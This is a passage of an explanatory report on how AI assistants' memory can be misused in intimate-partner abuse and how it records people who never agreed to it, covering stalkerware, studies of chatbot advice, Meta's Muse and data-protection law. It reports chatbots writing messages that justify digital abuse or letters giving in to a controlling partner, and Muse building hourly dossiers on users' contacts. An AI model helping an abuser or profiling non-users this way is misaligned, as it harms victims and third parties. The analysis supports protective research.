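When an app store bans stalkerware, vendors can still sell it from their own websites, often as a product for parents. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (Maier, Tanczer and Klausner, 2025) compared 20 parental-control apps downloaded directly from vendors with 20 from Google's store.

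| | From vendors' websites | From Google's store |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised the app's name on the phone | 17 | 0 |
| Had no feature specific to parenting, such as time limits | 5 | 0 |
| Had no privacy policy that covered the app | 10 | 1 |
| Matched known technical signs of stalkerware | 8 | 3 |

The vendors advertised twelve of their apps as able to monitor adults-only dating services such as Tinder. Three apps sent sensitive data without encryption.

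The matches with known signs of stalkerware are weaker evidence than they may seem. One of the three matches from Google's store was Life360, a family location app with more than 100 million downloads that doesn't hide itself, so a match may mean only that somebody has listed the app as open to misuse. The disguises are stronger evidence, though not conclusive. A parent might want a hidden app because their teenager keeps deleting the visible one, but a wife would have just as much trouble finding that app.

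### Leaks and law enforcement

Stalkerware firms collect highly private data and have often protected it badly. Besides the mSpy leak, Maier and colleagues cite breaches that exposed more than 60,000 users of XNSpy and 130,000 accounts at Retina-X and FlexiSpy. In 2018, hackers who broke into two stalkerware firms obtained private messages, some apparently written by children about problems at school. A person monitored by their partner can therefore also have their data exposed to strangers when a company they may never have heard of is breached.

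US authorities have acted against only a few vendors. In 2014, the Justice Department indicted the makers of the StealthGenie app. Some other vendors then seem to have stopped advertising their products for catching cheating partners and started advertising them for monitoring children and employees, though the case probably had less effect on the software itself.

The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, brought its first stalkerware case in 2019, against Retina-X. The settlement barred the company from selling monitoring apps unless it took steps to ensure that customers used them for legitimate purposes. In 2021, the agency banned the maker of SpyFone and its chief executive from the surveillance business and ordered the company to delete the data it had secretly collected. Such orders bind only the companies and people they name. When Maier and colleagues surveyed the market in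 2024, the website for MobileSpy, formerly a Retina-X product, redirected visitors to mSpy.

Criminal convictions are still unusual. *Stalkerware Vendor's Guilty Plea* (Lee, January 2026) reported that a consumer spyware vendor had pleaded guilty in the United States, and called the plea a rare legal victory. Dual-use products are harder to prosecute because the vendor can point to a lawful purpose. The law may not cover the customer's actions either. Sugiura and colleagues note that in England and Wales, a person who looks through a joint account may commit no computer offence, although a 2021 law made it easier to treat such acts as part of a pattern of controlling behaviour, including after a couple has separated.

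### The danger of cutting off access

Across these studies, abusers needed access far more than skill, and most of the tools they used were sold or built for legitimate purposes. Changing the passwords and deleting the app can remove that access, but doing so suddenly can put the victim in danger.

An abuser who can no longer monitor the victim's phone will probably notice. They may suspect that the victim is planning to leave or has gone to the police, and may turn to threats or violence to regain control. The FTC tells victims to talk to a domestic violence advocate before they remove stalkerware. *Stalkerware*, a guide from the US National Network to End Domestic Violence, advises people to think about their safety before they even look for stalkerware. Levy and Schneier add that victims may be better off if the abuser doesn't know they have discovered the monitoring.

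This advice rests mainly on the experience of advocates and survivors, and none of these studies measured how often removal leads to violence. But the possible violence is severe, and a short delay may do little harm by comparison if the abuser has already been watching for months. Leaving the software in place is also risky, since the abuser can still follow the victim to a shelter or read her messages to a lawyer. Freed and colleagues suggest that future tools could give victims finer control, for instance by continuing to send the abuser harmless information.

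Removal can also destroy evidence that the victim may need in court. The FTC and NNEDV therefore suggest documenting the monitoring first. They also suggest asking for help from a device the abuser can't monitor, such as a friend's phone.

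## An assistant's memory in the hands of a partner

A woman who borrows a friend's phone to get help may well ask an AI assistant. If she logs in to her own account, the assistant saves the question to her record, and her partner may be able to read it at home that evening.

Partners can misuse an assistant's memory in three main ways:

- opening a partner's assistant, then reading the old conversations or asking it questions
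- controlling the account or device through which a partner uses an assistant
- feeding a partner's messages and history into one's own assistant, which then keeps a file on them

The evidence on all three is thin, and much of it comes from the press and from people's own accounts.

### Reading a partner's chats

Bustle's *ChatGPT Encouraged My Partner To Break Up With Me* describes two cases in some detail. In one, Lindsey Hall borrowed her sleeping boyfriend's laptop to finish a work email, using a password he had given her. When she opened ChatGPT to check the email's tone, she saw that it had titled one of his conversations "relationship issues and uncertainty". In nearly two months of messages, he had told it his doubts about her looks, her past and whether he loved her.

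The other woman, Claire, deliberately looked through her boyfriend's ChatGPT because he had become distant. She logged in with a password he had once shared so that she could organise his inbox. His latest question was "How do I explain the breakup?" He was angry and called what she had done a violation of privacy. Under contextual integrity he had a point, because he had given her the password for a different purpose. Claire hadn't thought of it as much of an intrusion, since she mostly used ChatGPT for homework and wouldn't have minded someone reading hers.

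Neither woman needed any technical skill, and neither case sounds like abuse. But an abuser could get in the same way.

Lenta.ru's *Мужчина прочитал переписку жены с ChatGPT и узнал неприятную правду* (2026) retells an unverified, anonymous Reddit post by a man who read in his wife's ChatGPT conversations that she was staying with him only because she had no money. The same discovery can be much more dangerous in an abusive relationship, because the husband would learn that he could keep her by controlling the money.

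There is no reliable estimate of how often partners read each other's AI chats. Haupt (2026), in *The New Relationship Minefield*, reported for TIME that people were finding painful secrets this way, and asked therapists how to handle them, but an article like this can't show how common it is. The surveys of phone snooping date from before most people had AI chats to find. There is more to find now that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily (Pew Research Center, 2026).

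### Controlling the account

A partner who pays for the subscription, owns the tablet or controls the email address that resets the password can read the assistant's memory whenever they like. Published reports of this are harder to find for assistants than for phone plans and other accounts, but abusers have controlled those so often that it probably happens with assistants too.

Connected accounts make this control more valuable to a partner. An assistant that can read a woman's email, calendar and bank account puts them all behind one login, and a personal agent may also be able to send messages in her name. If she changes her email password after a separation but forgets to secure the assistant, her former partner may still find copies of what it read earlier. The man who got his former partner's new address from her food delivery account took advantage of a similar oversight.

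Deleting the record helps, but may not remove everything. After Jarin and colleagues deleted everything from their test accounts, all five assistants could still reveal some personal details, although far fewer than before. The researchers warn that this could expose people who share an account.

### Keeping a file on a partner

*Chapter One*, an essay by jessmaeve about a partner of 23 years, is one of the most detailed accounts of an abuser using his own assistant. He made her give friends and family the number of a phone line that recorded and transcribed every call. He pasted the transcripts into ChatGPT for "tone analysis" and built a custom model to search her journals, poems and essays. When he confronted her with the results, he treated a pause or a wrong date as proof that she was lying.

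She had told him about past affairs, and he used those admissions as material too. She believes the chatbot gave him language for the abuse and made his accusations sound authoritative, but did not cause the abuse, which included physical violence and control of her money. This is one side of one relationship, but other reports describe similar behaviour. Metacast's *Weaponising AI* (2025) presents a podcast episode on abusers who feed ChatGPT intimate details about their partners and get back "performance reviews" that shame them. *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, Harrison Dupré's report for Futurism, describes spouses who turn ChatGPT on each other during arguments. One man said his wife asked ChatGPT to respond when their 10-year-old son texted them from another room, begging them not to divorce.

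Uploading a partner's messages is not abusive in itself. Claire's boyfriend sent ChatGPT screenshots of her texts to ask how he should reply, which is similar to showing them to a friend. *Coercive control*, from Australia's online safety regulator eSafety, defines the term as a pattern of abusive behaviour that controls someone through manipulation, pressure and fear. The behaviour jessmaeve describes fits this definition, unlike the screenshots, although in both cases a company ended up with a woman's private messages.

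Memory could make such a file worse over time. If an assistant saves a husband's complaint that his wife is manipulative, it may treat the complaint as background information the next time he asks about her. The model in Liu and Ding's tests similarly followed stored claims over contrary evidence.

Many chatbots will also help an abuser justify himself. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, asked six of them for short first-person messages defending digital abuse, such as tracking a woman who had objected to it. Each chatbot received 1,600 prompts. Four refused fewer than 1% of them. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most, so the researchers tested those two further with pairs of prompts that differed only in who the target was. ChatGPT was 4.4 times as likely to comply when the target was a partner as when she was a stranger or acquaintance,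 and Claude was 10.8 times as likely.

These ratios come from scenarios that the researchers chose largely because the models had already failed on them. Across all 1,600 prompts, Claude complied only 3.4% of the time. The four chatbots that hardly ever refused seem the more serious problem. Still, a partner is much more likely than a stranger to have the woman's password, so it would make more sense for a chatbot to be stricter with partners than with strangers.

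### How an assistant compares with stalkerware

| | Stalkerware | The victim's own assistant | The abuser's assistant, with a file on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | The abuser | Usually the victim | The abuser |
| Is it hidden? | Usually | No, but the victim may not know that someone else reads it | It isn't on the victim's devices |
| What it collects | Location, messages, calls and so on, automatically | What the victim types, plus connected accounts | Whatever the abuser gives it |
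| Work of reading it | Going through logs | Opening a chat or asking a question | Asking a question |
| Can the victim tell? | Sometimes, by finding the app | Often not, as a chat looks the same after someone has read it | Usually only if the abuser reveals it |
| What the maker intended | Monitoring, often in the name of child safety | Helping the user | Helping the user |

The victim's own assistant is more like a dual-use app than stalkerware, because it becomes a means of surveillance only when the wrong person opens it. An anti-spyware scan won't help because there is no malicious app to find. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) explores using the phone itself to identify who is holding it and what they are doing, so that a worried owner has some evidence.

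The abuser's assistant is closer to stalkerware in purpose, since he is the one using it on her. But it needs messages or recordings that have been gathered some other way. Jessmaeve's partner got his from the phone line. Stalkerware could also supply them, which would make the two more dangerous together than either is alone.

Perhaps the biggest difference between assistants and stalkerware is that people choose assistants and benefit from them. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. One had stopped going to therapy because of the cost, and others didn't want to burden their friends. They valued being able to talk at any hour without being judged, although some became dependent on the chatbots or found that they agreed too readily. Because controlling partners often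 cut people off from friends and family, an assistant may be one of the few confidants a victim has left.

### Fears and plans

An assistant's memory may also contain information that stalkerware could not easily collect. A monitoring app can record where a woman went and what she wrote to her sister, while her assistant may also have stored what she decided not to tell her sister.

Vecchione and colleagues' participants had shared diagnoses, relationship conflicts, traumatic experiences and money problems. One of them said that anyone who wanted to know their deepest fears and insecurities "could just log into my bots". Respondents quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) said they discuss subjects such as sexuality, illness and legal issues with AI but not with people. People in romantic relationships with AI characters may be keeping the relationship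 itself secret. A participant in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) worried about users being "outed" to their parents or wives.

In DuckDuckGo's larger *Survey* (2026), 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. That list doesn't include partners, so we can't tell from this figure how many people confide things they are hiding from a husband or wife. The result also calls for some caution because DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and, as PPC Land (2026) notes, ran the study itself, with an online panel of 1,944 US adults.

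Plans are probably the most dangerous thing for an abuser to find. Suppose a woman asks her assistant over several weeks about rents in another town, how courts decide custody, and how long her savings would last. Her browser history might show the same topics, but the assistant may have combined them into a budget and a dated list of steps. A partner who reads that plan could empty the bank account or hide the passports before she leaves.

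A man with ten minutes on his partner's phone can't read three years of her conversations, but he can ask her assistant a few questions about her. Assistants do answer such questions, which is how Jarin and colleagues got most of their evidence. This is the sharpest difference from older forms of snooping, in which the amount of material gave the victim some protection.

The answers can also be wrong, because assistants sometimes save things the user never said. A woman might ask for help with a short story about a wife who is hiding money, or ask on behalf of a friend who is having an affair. If the assistant saved either as a fact about her, a jealous husband could take it for a confession.

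### The advice chatbots give to victims

The other side of the comparison is that survivors themselves ask chatbots for help. Two studies from 2026 tested the answers.

In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected questions about partners who use technology to monitor, harass or control someone. The questions came from earlier research, Reddit and Quora. The researchers put 193 of them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots designed for survivors, Ruth and Aimee, with instructions that stressed the survivor's safety. Two researchers rated the answers.

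They judged 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and found that 60% left out critical safety warnings. In eight answers about spyware on a phone, OpenAI's model recommended a VPN, which hides internet traffic from the network but doesn't stop an app already on the phone from reading the screen. The researchers also showed answers to 114 survivors. Some found them far too long or hard to follow, and some worried that following the advice could make the abuser more dangerous.

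The 81% figure may sound worse than it is, because it includes answers that omit a useful step as well as those that are plainly wrong. The missing warnings are harder to excuse. The models are also old now, and the study didn't compare their answers with what a survivor would find elsewhere.

*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar et al., 2026) compares Google results, Reddit replies and chatbot answers to questions about stalking. The researchers drew 2,797 questions from a decade of posts to a Reddit forum on the subject and collected 250 answers from five chatbots. They checked a sample by hand for "damaging guidance", meaning advice that could put a victim at greater risk, such as telling her to change a password at once when her abuser would notice.

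| Source of advice | Share with damaging guidance |
|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 19.6% |
| Web pages found through Google | 17.3% |
| Reddit threads | 13.3% |

This doesn't show that chatbots are worse than web pages. With 250 answers, the chatbot figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. People also tend to read more than one page. If the risks were independent, someone who read three pages would have a 43% chance of seeing damaging guidance (1 − 0.827³). Pages on the same topic probably share mistakes, so the actual chance would be lower.

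The alternatives have other problems. About two thirds of the questions led to at least one web page containing a link that several security tools had flagged, and more than a fifth attracted a toxic comment on Reddit. Specialised chatbots were not reliably safer, and one, HopeChat, did worse than the general-purpose models on several measures.

Abusers ask questions as well. Tabassum and colleagues removed 242 questions that seemed to come from people with abusive intentions, and Prakash and colleagues flagged 54 of their 193 questions as possibly coming from such people. Some people wanted to know which spyware works on a recent iPhone. A chatbot often has only the user's word for who is the victim.

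### An apology to a controlling partner

Sometimes the victim asks for something that would help the abuser. In *Same violence, different answer*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) wrote a request in the voice of a woman whose boyfriend wants to see her location at all times. She had refused, he was hurt, and now she wants help writing a letter that apologises, takes all the blame and promises to turn on tracking. They sent eight versions of the request to seven models in nine languages, seven times each, for 3,528 replies.

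GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote a letter giving in. The other five models did so in 30% of English replies, 64% of Hindi replies and 80% of Chinese replies. DeepSeek V4 Flash held back in 84% of its English replies but only 2% of its Chinese ones.

Most of the letters came with good advice, and two thirds appeared in replies that plainly called the boyfriend's behaviour control or something similar. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash described his argument as manipulation and then drafted a letter agreeing to share her location, and he would see only the letter.

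His excuse also affected the replies. The five less consistent models held back in 67% of replies when he said he wanted to keep her safe, compared with 45% when he spoke only of love. Saying that an earlier girlfriend had cheated on him made no difference. The infidelity forums that Tseng and colleagues studied suggest that a partner's past betrayal is a common argument for total access, so models should probably be more cautious when a user makes that argument.

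The study treats refusing to write the letter as the protective response, and this is usually right. But a woman who is frightened of what her partner will do tonight may have good reason to placate him, and a refusal could leave her to write the letter alone. The researchers' own standard is a human advocate, who would discuss the request with her and let her decide. A chatbot could do the same, starting by asking whether she feels safe.

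These tests used single messages to models with no memory of the user. Coercive control is a pattern, so an assistant that remembered a woman's earlier conversations might recognise it even when her latest message seems to describe an ordinary quarrel. It might notice, for example, that the boyfriend who wants her location also made her stop seeing two friends in March. This may be the best argument for letting an assistant remember such things, but the stored memories would also leave a longer record for him to find.

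### The record as evidence

A survivor who tells her assistant about each incident may have something like a diary, with dates she would otherwise have forgotten. A copy on the provider's servers could survive even if her partner smashed her phone. She might use this record to prepare a statement for the police or to show a lawyer how his behaviour had changed.

But if her partner can open the account, he may be able to delete the conversations. He could also add to them, and even if he never did, his lawyer could argue that nobody knows who typed what. A copy kept somewhere he can't reach would be more useful, provided she can make one safely.

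The record can also hurt her in court. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report on a growing number of Americans whose private chats have become public in court cases, and says that opponents in civil suits can seek them. In a custody dispute, her conversations about her husband's threats might support her case, but he might also use a conversation about her drinking against her.

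### Parents and teenagers

Parents have a general duty to supervise their children that partners do not have towards each other. A parent who reads an eight-year-old's conversations with an assistant may be doing what a careful parent should. The case for reading everything weakens as the child gets older. A sixteen-year-old might want to ask whether they are gay, or what to do about a father who hits them, but may not ask if they expect a parent to read the answer.

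Parents still need to know about some dangers, such as a suicide plan or an adult arranging to meet the child, but they don't necessarily have to read every conversation to find out. It also matters whether the teenager knows about the oversight, because a teenager whose parent reads in secret has no reason to take some questions to a doctor or a teacher instead.

A parent with a good reason to open a child's account may also learn about other people. If a mother has moved to escape a violent husband, he may still have lawful access to their daughter's tablet. The girl might ask her assistant which bus goes from the new flat to school, and her father could then work out where her mother lives.

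## People named in the record who never agreed to it

The mother in the new flat may never have used an AI assistant, but her daughter revealed information about her by asking one about the bus. The mother is a named third party, a person who appears in someone else's record without having agreed to it.

Researchers call the wider problem interdependent privacy, because one person's privacy depends on what others disclose. Early work looked at Facebook apps, which could once collect data about the friends of anyone who installed them. About 270,000 people installed the personality quiz behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and Facebook estimated that the firm got data on up to 87 million people, or more than 300 for each person who had agreed. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) looks for the same problem in the privacy policies of household devices, which can record visitors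 as well as owners.

Avoiding AI assistants gives a person little protection from appearing in their records. Suppose a woman who avoids AI has 100 regular contacts, and each has a 1% chance of using an agent that reads their messages. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one of them uses such an agent is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 5% each, it is over 99%. Friends tend to use the same products, so the real chance is lower for some people and higher for others, but she can't change it through her own settings.

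Research on how assistants involve people other than their user has rarely looked at those who appear in the user's data. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user but ended up involving more people. Of the 123 instances of involvement it counted, only 8 concerned people who appeared through information in the user's emails, messages or files. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study and don't measure how many people are affected. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that imitated one of the researchers using ten years of his messages, which involved 2,949 other people.

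### What Muse writes about a user's contacts

TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (6 October 2026) reported that Muse's internal instructions tell it to keep pages on the people in its user's life and to update them every hour. The pages cover people the user has mentioned in chats, messages and emails that Muse has read, including people who don't use Muse. They record how the user and each person met, which interests they share, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" within their social group.

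TIME found the instructions in files and logs that users can open through Muse's file browser. The article shows what Meta instructs Muse to write, but not how many pages a typical user has, how accurate they are, or how often they contain sensitive information. A Meta spokesperson didn't dispute the findings.

The spokesperson replied that Muse remembers what matters to its user, including "information about others that you choose to share", to be a helpful assistant. Meta also says the data doesn't go to its advertising system or to other users' agents. TIME noticed that the instructions describe agents on many machines teaching each other "through shared lessons", after removing names and other identifying details. Meta answered that it uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and doesn't pass them directly from one user's machine to another.

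Meta's assurances, if true, rule out some of the worst uses of the pages, but they don't justify having a page for someone who never signed up. "Choose to share" also overstates how deliberate the user's sharing is. A user might connect a mailbox to find a flight confirmation and, with that one choice, also share a 2019 email in which they told their sister about a friend's divorce.

### The diary argument

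There is a respectable argument that recording people in an assistant's memory without their consent doesn't wrong them. People may remember what their friends tell them, and nobody expects a diarist to get permission from everyone in the diary. On this view, an assistant's memory does the same thing as a diary more effectively, and doing a permissible thing more effectively doesn't make it wrong.

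The claim about memory and diaries is nearly right. If a diarist needed consent to write about her friends, every acquaintance could veto her account of her own life. Notes also help people who forget names and faces maintain friendships. But even on paper there are limits. A friend who says "please don't write this down" is making a reasonable request, and a man who fills notebooks with his former girlfriend's movements is doing something alarming even if every entry is true.

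The comparison between an assistant and a diary is much weaker. Writing takes effort, so diarists leave most people out. A diarist who spent ten minutes on each page would need almost 500 hours to cover everybody in Wellyanto and colleagues' archive, while Muse returns to its pages every hour. Scale can't be the whole objection, because three thousand harmless pages would hurt nobody. The problem is that no one has to decide whether a particular fact about a friend is worth writing down.

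A diary is arranged by date, so someone looking for everything written in it about one friend would have to read years of entries about work and the weather. Muse's pages are arranged by person, and anyone who gets into the account can ask about that friend directly. Address books are also arranged by person, but they rarely record friends' quarrels.

Software that builds a profile may record a guess that a user's friend is pregnant, perhaps as a fact, where a diarist might decide not to write it down. ChatGPT's saved memories also sometimes go beyond what the user said. The user can correct them, but a friend who doesn't know about the record can't.

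Muse's pages are stored on Meta's servers, not kept in a drawer like most diaries. Email companies have stored people's letters about their friends for decades, which is a good defense of Meta's custody of the pages. Unlike Muse, though, those companies mostly kept what people had written and didn't compose descriptions of the people mentioned. Meta has promised an encrypted version of Muse that would remove much of this objection, but TIME noted in October that it wasn't available yet.

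Finally, an agent can act on its notes, unlike a diary. If it has a note that two friends have fallen out, it might leave one of them off the invitations it sends, and neither would know why.

A permissible activity can also become impermissible when it is done more efficiently. A man who looks out of his window now and then will learn roughly when the family opposite comes home. A camera that films their front door all day would record this more accurately, but most families would object to it. They can tolerate the neighbour because he misses most of what happens and forgets the rest.

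### A birthday, an abortion and a dispute at work

How much of the diary argument survives depends on the fact. Take a friend's birthday first. She has told plenty of people and would like them to remember. An assistant that reminds the user does the job of a calendar on the kitchen wall, and it would be silly to ask for her consent. (It could drop the year, since a full date of birth is useful to identity thieves.)

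Suppose another friend texts the user to ask for a lift to a clinic. She is having an abortion and has told no one else. The user will remember this, and may want advice on how to support her. A page that still records the abortion three years later helps neither of them, and could do her serious harm if her family saw it or if she lived somewhere that punishes abortion. She told one person in confidence, so under contextual integrity the page breaks the terms on which she shared the information. Even if she had kept the reason to herself, an assistant could have worked it out from the user's calendar, a parking receipt and a question about painkillers.

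A workplace dispute is a harder case. A colleague emails the user about a row with their manager and says he may file a complaint. The user could be a witness, so it would be sensible to keep dated notes. An employee being bullied by a colleague has an even better reason to keep notes, and shouldn't have to tell the bully about them. The diary argument is strongest in cases like these.

But a page like Muse's would go beyond such notes. It might describe the colleague as being in conflict with management, based on a few angry emails. If the user later asks the assistant to draft a reference for the colleague, that description may affect the draft, and he can't correct the page because he doesn't know it exists.

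### European law exempts the user

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to what an individual does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Recital 18, part of the regulation's preamble, gives correspondence, keeping addresses and social networking as examples, provided they have no connection with professional or commercial activity. The exemption puts people's handling of their own correspondence outside the regulation, as Wellyanto and colleagues point out, but doesn't give them permission for it.

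The EU's Court of Justice has read the exemption narrowly, starting under the directive that the GDPR replaced. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, put up web pages about herself and 18 colleagues. The pages mentioned people's jobs and hobbies, and that one woman had hurt her foot and was working half-time. In 2003 the court ruled that the exemption covers private and family life, not publishing to an unlimited audience on the internet. It also ruled that the mention of the injured foot counted as health data.

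František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, installed a camera after someone had repeatedly broken his windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The court held in 2014 that filming a public space was not a purely household activity, although the law might still allow it to protect his family and property. It also said that writing letters and keeping address books do count as household activities, even when they incidentally concern other people's private lives.

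A 2018 case is closer to an assistant's memory. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took notes on the people they visited, including their beliefs and family circumstances, to help with later visits. The people hadn't agreed and didn't know. The court ruled that the notes fell outside the exemption because preaching extends beyond the preachers' private lives and because some of the data went to the congregations. It added that the religious community could be jointly responsible for the notes even if it had no access to them.

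A page about a friend that only the user can open looks more like an address book than a website or a street camera. The exemption therefore probably covers both the birthday and the abortion, because it depends on the setting and the audience, not on how sensitive a fact is. It is less certain to cover the dispute, which is connected with work, especially if the user is a manager who relies on the assistant to handle staff.

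### Whether the company is responsible

Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to companies that supply the means for exempt household activities. The provider's duties to the friend depend on its legal role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and must answer to the people the data describes. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and owes its duties mostly to the controller. If Meta were only a processor for an exempt user, the friend would have nobody to turn to.

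TIME's findings make that position hard to defend. Users didn't ask Muse to update the pages every hour, and they didn't choose what goes in them. Meta wrote the instructions, and it uses the de-identified lessons for its own purpose of improving its product. That looks like what a controller does, though Meta could reply that it only supplies a tool that each user switches on. The question was still open in Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Rijo (2026) reported in PPC Land's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the British data protection regulator was asking who counts as the controller of an AI agent as it prepared a statutory code.

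A controller also needs a legal ground for holding the data. For the birthday, Meta could probably rely on "legitimate interests", which means weighing the benefit against the friend's rights. The GDPR is much stricter about health data. The obvious ground would be explicit consent from the friend who had the abortion, and the user can't give it for her. It wouldn't help much that the assistant had only inferred the abortion, because in 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that information from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation gets the same special protection as a direct statement of it.

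### What a non-user can ask for

If Meta is the controller, the friend has a right to learn that the page exists, to see it, to object to it and, in many circumstances, to have it erased. All of these rights are difficult to use.

Under the GDPR, a controller that gets data about a person from somebody else must normally tell that person within a month and say where the data came from. The controller is exempt if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, which may be the case if Muse knows the friend only as "Sam from climbing". If Meta did reach her, the notice would reveal that the user's agent had a file on her, and in the bullying case the bully would learn that somebody was keeping notes.

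To see her page, the friend would have to ask Meta to search millions of users' private files for someone who matched her description. The page also describes the user's life, and under the GDPR, giving one person a copy must not harm the rights of others. Without this limit, an abusive husband could demand to see what his wife's assistant had stored about him.

Erasing the page about her is safer because nobody has to show it to her. But the user might mention her again the next day, and Muse would start a new page. Meta could prevent that by keeping a list of people Muse must not write about, but that list would itself be a record of people who may have something to hide.

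If only the user held the encryption key, Meta couldn't read the friend's page, but it also couldn't find the page if the friend asked to see or delete it. The GDPR largely excuses controllers from such requests when they can't identify the person. Most friends would probably still be better off with the encryption.

Meta gives users controls over its Muse agent, but not the people named in their records. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, reported for Cybernews in October that non-users had no way to opt out. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the agent's launch in the EU on 7 December. According to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026), users there decide separately what Muse may read, whether their conversations help improve Meta's models, and whether to approve an email or a purchase.

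### American state law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) count 19 states that have followed California in passing consumer privacy laws, and consider California's the strongest. California's law gives residents six rights, including the right to know what a business has collected about them, to correct it and to delete it. These state laws regulate businesses, so they don't apply to a user who keeps notes on friends, even without an exemption.

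California's act defines a consumer as a resident, customer or not, so someone who has never used Muse could in principle ask Meta what it holds about them. But the right to delete, as it stood after voters amended the act in 2020, covers only information a business collected from the consumer. News of the abortion reached Muse through the user's account, so the friend might be able to learn about her page but not to have it deleted.

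Virginia's 2021 act is broader on this point, because its right to delete includes data that a company obtained about a person from other sources. But it doesn't protect people acting in an employment context, which could exclude the colleague and his dispute.

### What regulators have done about Muse

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was already looking at agents when Muse arrived there. In October, Stan (2026) reported in The Next Web article *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that ten developers had changed their data practices. The ICO's Richard Nevinson warned that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

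Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold said the ICO had told Meta beforehand that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting. *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competition and financial regulators issued their own statements the same day.

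The words "the wider public" matter most to non-users because they imply that people without an account should have some control too. The ICO didn't explain how that would work, and its statement announced no investigation or order. In the United States, the privacy group EPIC criticised Muse in *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, warning that the word "agent" may mislead people into thinking the software has a duty to serve its user's interests; it has even less of a duty to the user's friends.

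### Three possible remedies

An assistant could remove names from what it stores, messaging services could ask the other person first, or providers could stop keeping standing files on people who don't use the product.

| Remedy | A friend's birthday | A friend's abortion | A colleague's dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing names | Ruins the reminder | Mostly works, unless other details identify her | Works in part, since job titles and events may identify him |
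| Consent controls in messaging services | Work, but nobody needs them | Cover her texts, but not what the user types | Cover chat messages, but probably not email |
| No standing files on non-users | Allows a reminder the user asks for | Keeps it out unless the user asks to save it | Allows the user's own notes, but no profile |

Wellyanto and colleagues removed other people's names from the archive behind their chatbot. They think this is promising but say it can stop a system from recalling useful information. A person also monitored every test for leaks about third parties and saw none. That isn't strong evidence, because the conversations were about invented emergencies, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and gave the chatbot little reason to mention anyone's private life.

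The notes about the abortion and the friend who had started drinking again would lose little without a name, but a birthday reminder needs one. An assistant could store "Person 14" instead and keep the list of names on the user's phone. That would protect the friend from a breach at the company, but not from somebody holding the phone.

Consent controls would give the other person in a conversation a say in whether an assistant can access it. When OpenAI connected ChatGPT to Apple Messages, critics objected mainly on behalf of the people at the other end, who were not notified and could not refuse. Wellyanto and colleagues argue that the messaging service should handle consent, because it can notify the other person, let them refuse for a particular conversation, and withdraw access later. According to PolitiFact, WhatsApp users can already switch off Meta's chatbot, but only one chat at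 a time.

A control that lets people refuse to have their messages read would have to apply to outside assistants too. ChatGPT reads Apple Messages from a copy on the user's computer, where the messaging service can't enforce a refusal. Email is harder still because the two people often use different companies. Notifying the other person also carries a risk, since a controlling husband who learned that his wife had connected an assistant might demand to see it.

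Wellyanto and colleagues leave open whether access should be off until the other person agrees or on until they object. Asking first is impractical for ten-year-old messages from people who have since died or changed their number. Leaving access on until someone objects works only if people find out about it. In July 2026, Meta let users make AI images of any adult with a public Instagram account, and Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) described the criticism that followed. The feature was on by default and didn't alert the people it depicted, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, and Meta withdrew it from Instagram after three days. People could come across those pictures themselves, but a friend is unlikely ever to see the page about her in somebody else's Muse.

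A norm against standing files would not depend on the friend finding out. An assistant could use what it reads about her for the current task and save a particular fact if the user asked, but it would not build or update a page about her unprompted. The user could still say "remember her birthday" or "keep a dated note of what he said in the meeting". After the trip to the clinic, the user could ask for a reminder to call her on Friday, and the assistant wouldn't need to store the reason.

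This norm handles all three cases better than the other remedies and requires less of everyone. Users would lose some convenience, such as a briefing on a friend's news before dinner, but they could get most of it back by asking the assistant to search their messages at that moment. That search is also the norm's main weakness, because anyone with access to the account could type "tell me everything about her" and have a dossier within a minute. But the dossier wouldn't exist until somebody asked for it, so an earlier breach couldn't expose it, and a wrong guess about her wouldn't sit in a file for years.

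Providers could adopt the norm without waiting for a court to decide who the controller is. Muse's users can open its files, so they could check whether Meta was following the norm, but the friend would have to rely on the user to check.

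## How long the record lasts and who can obtain it

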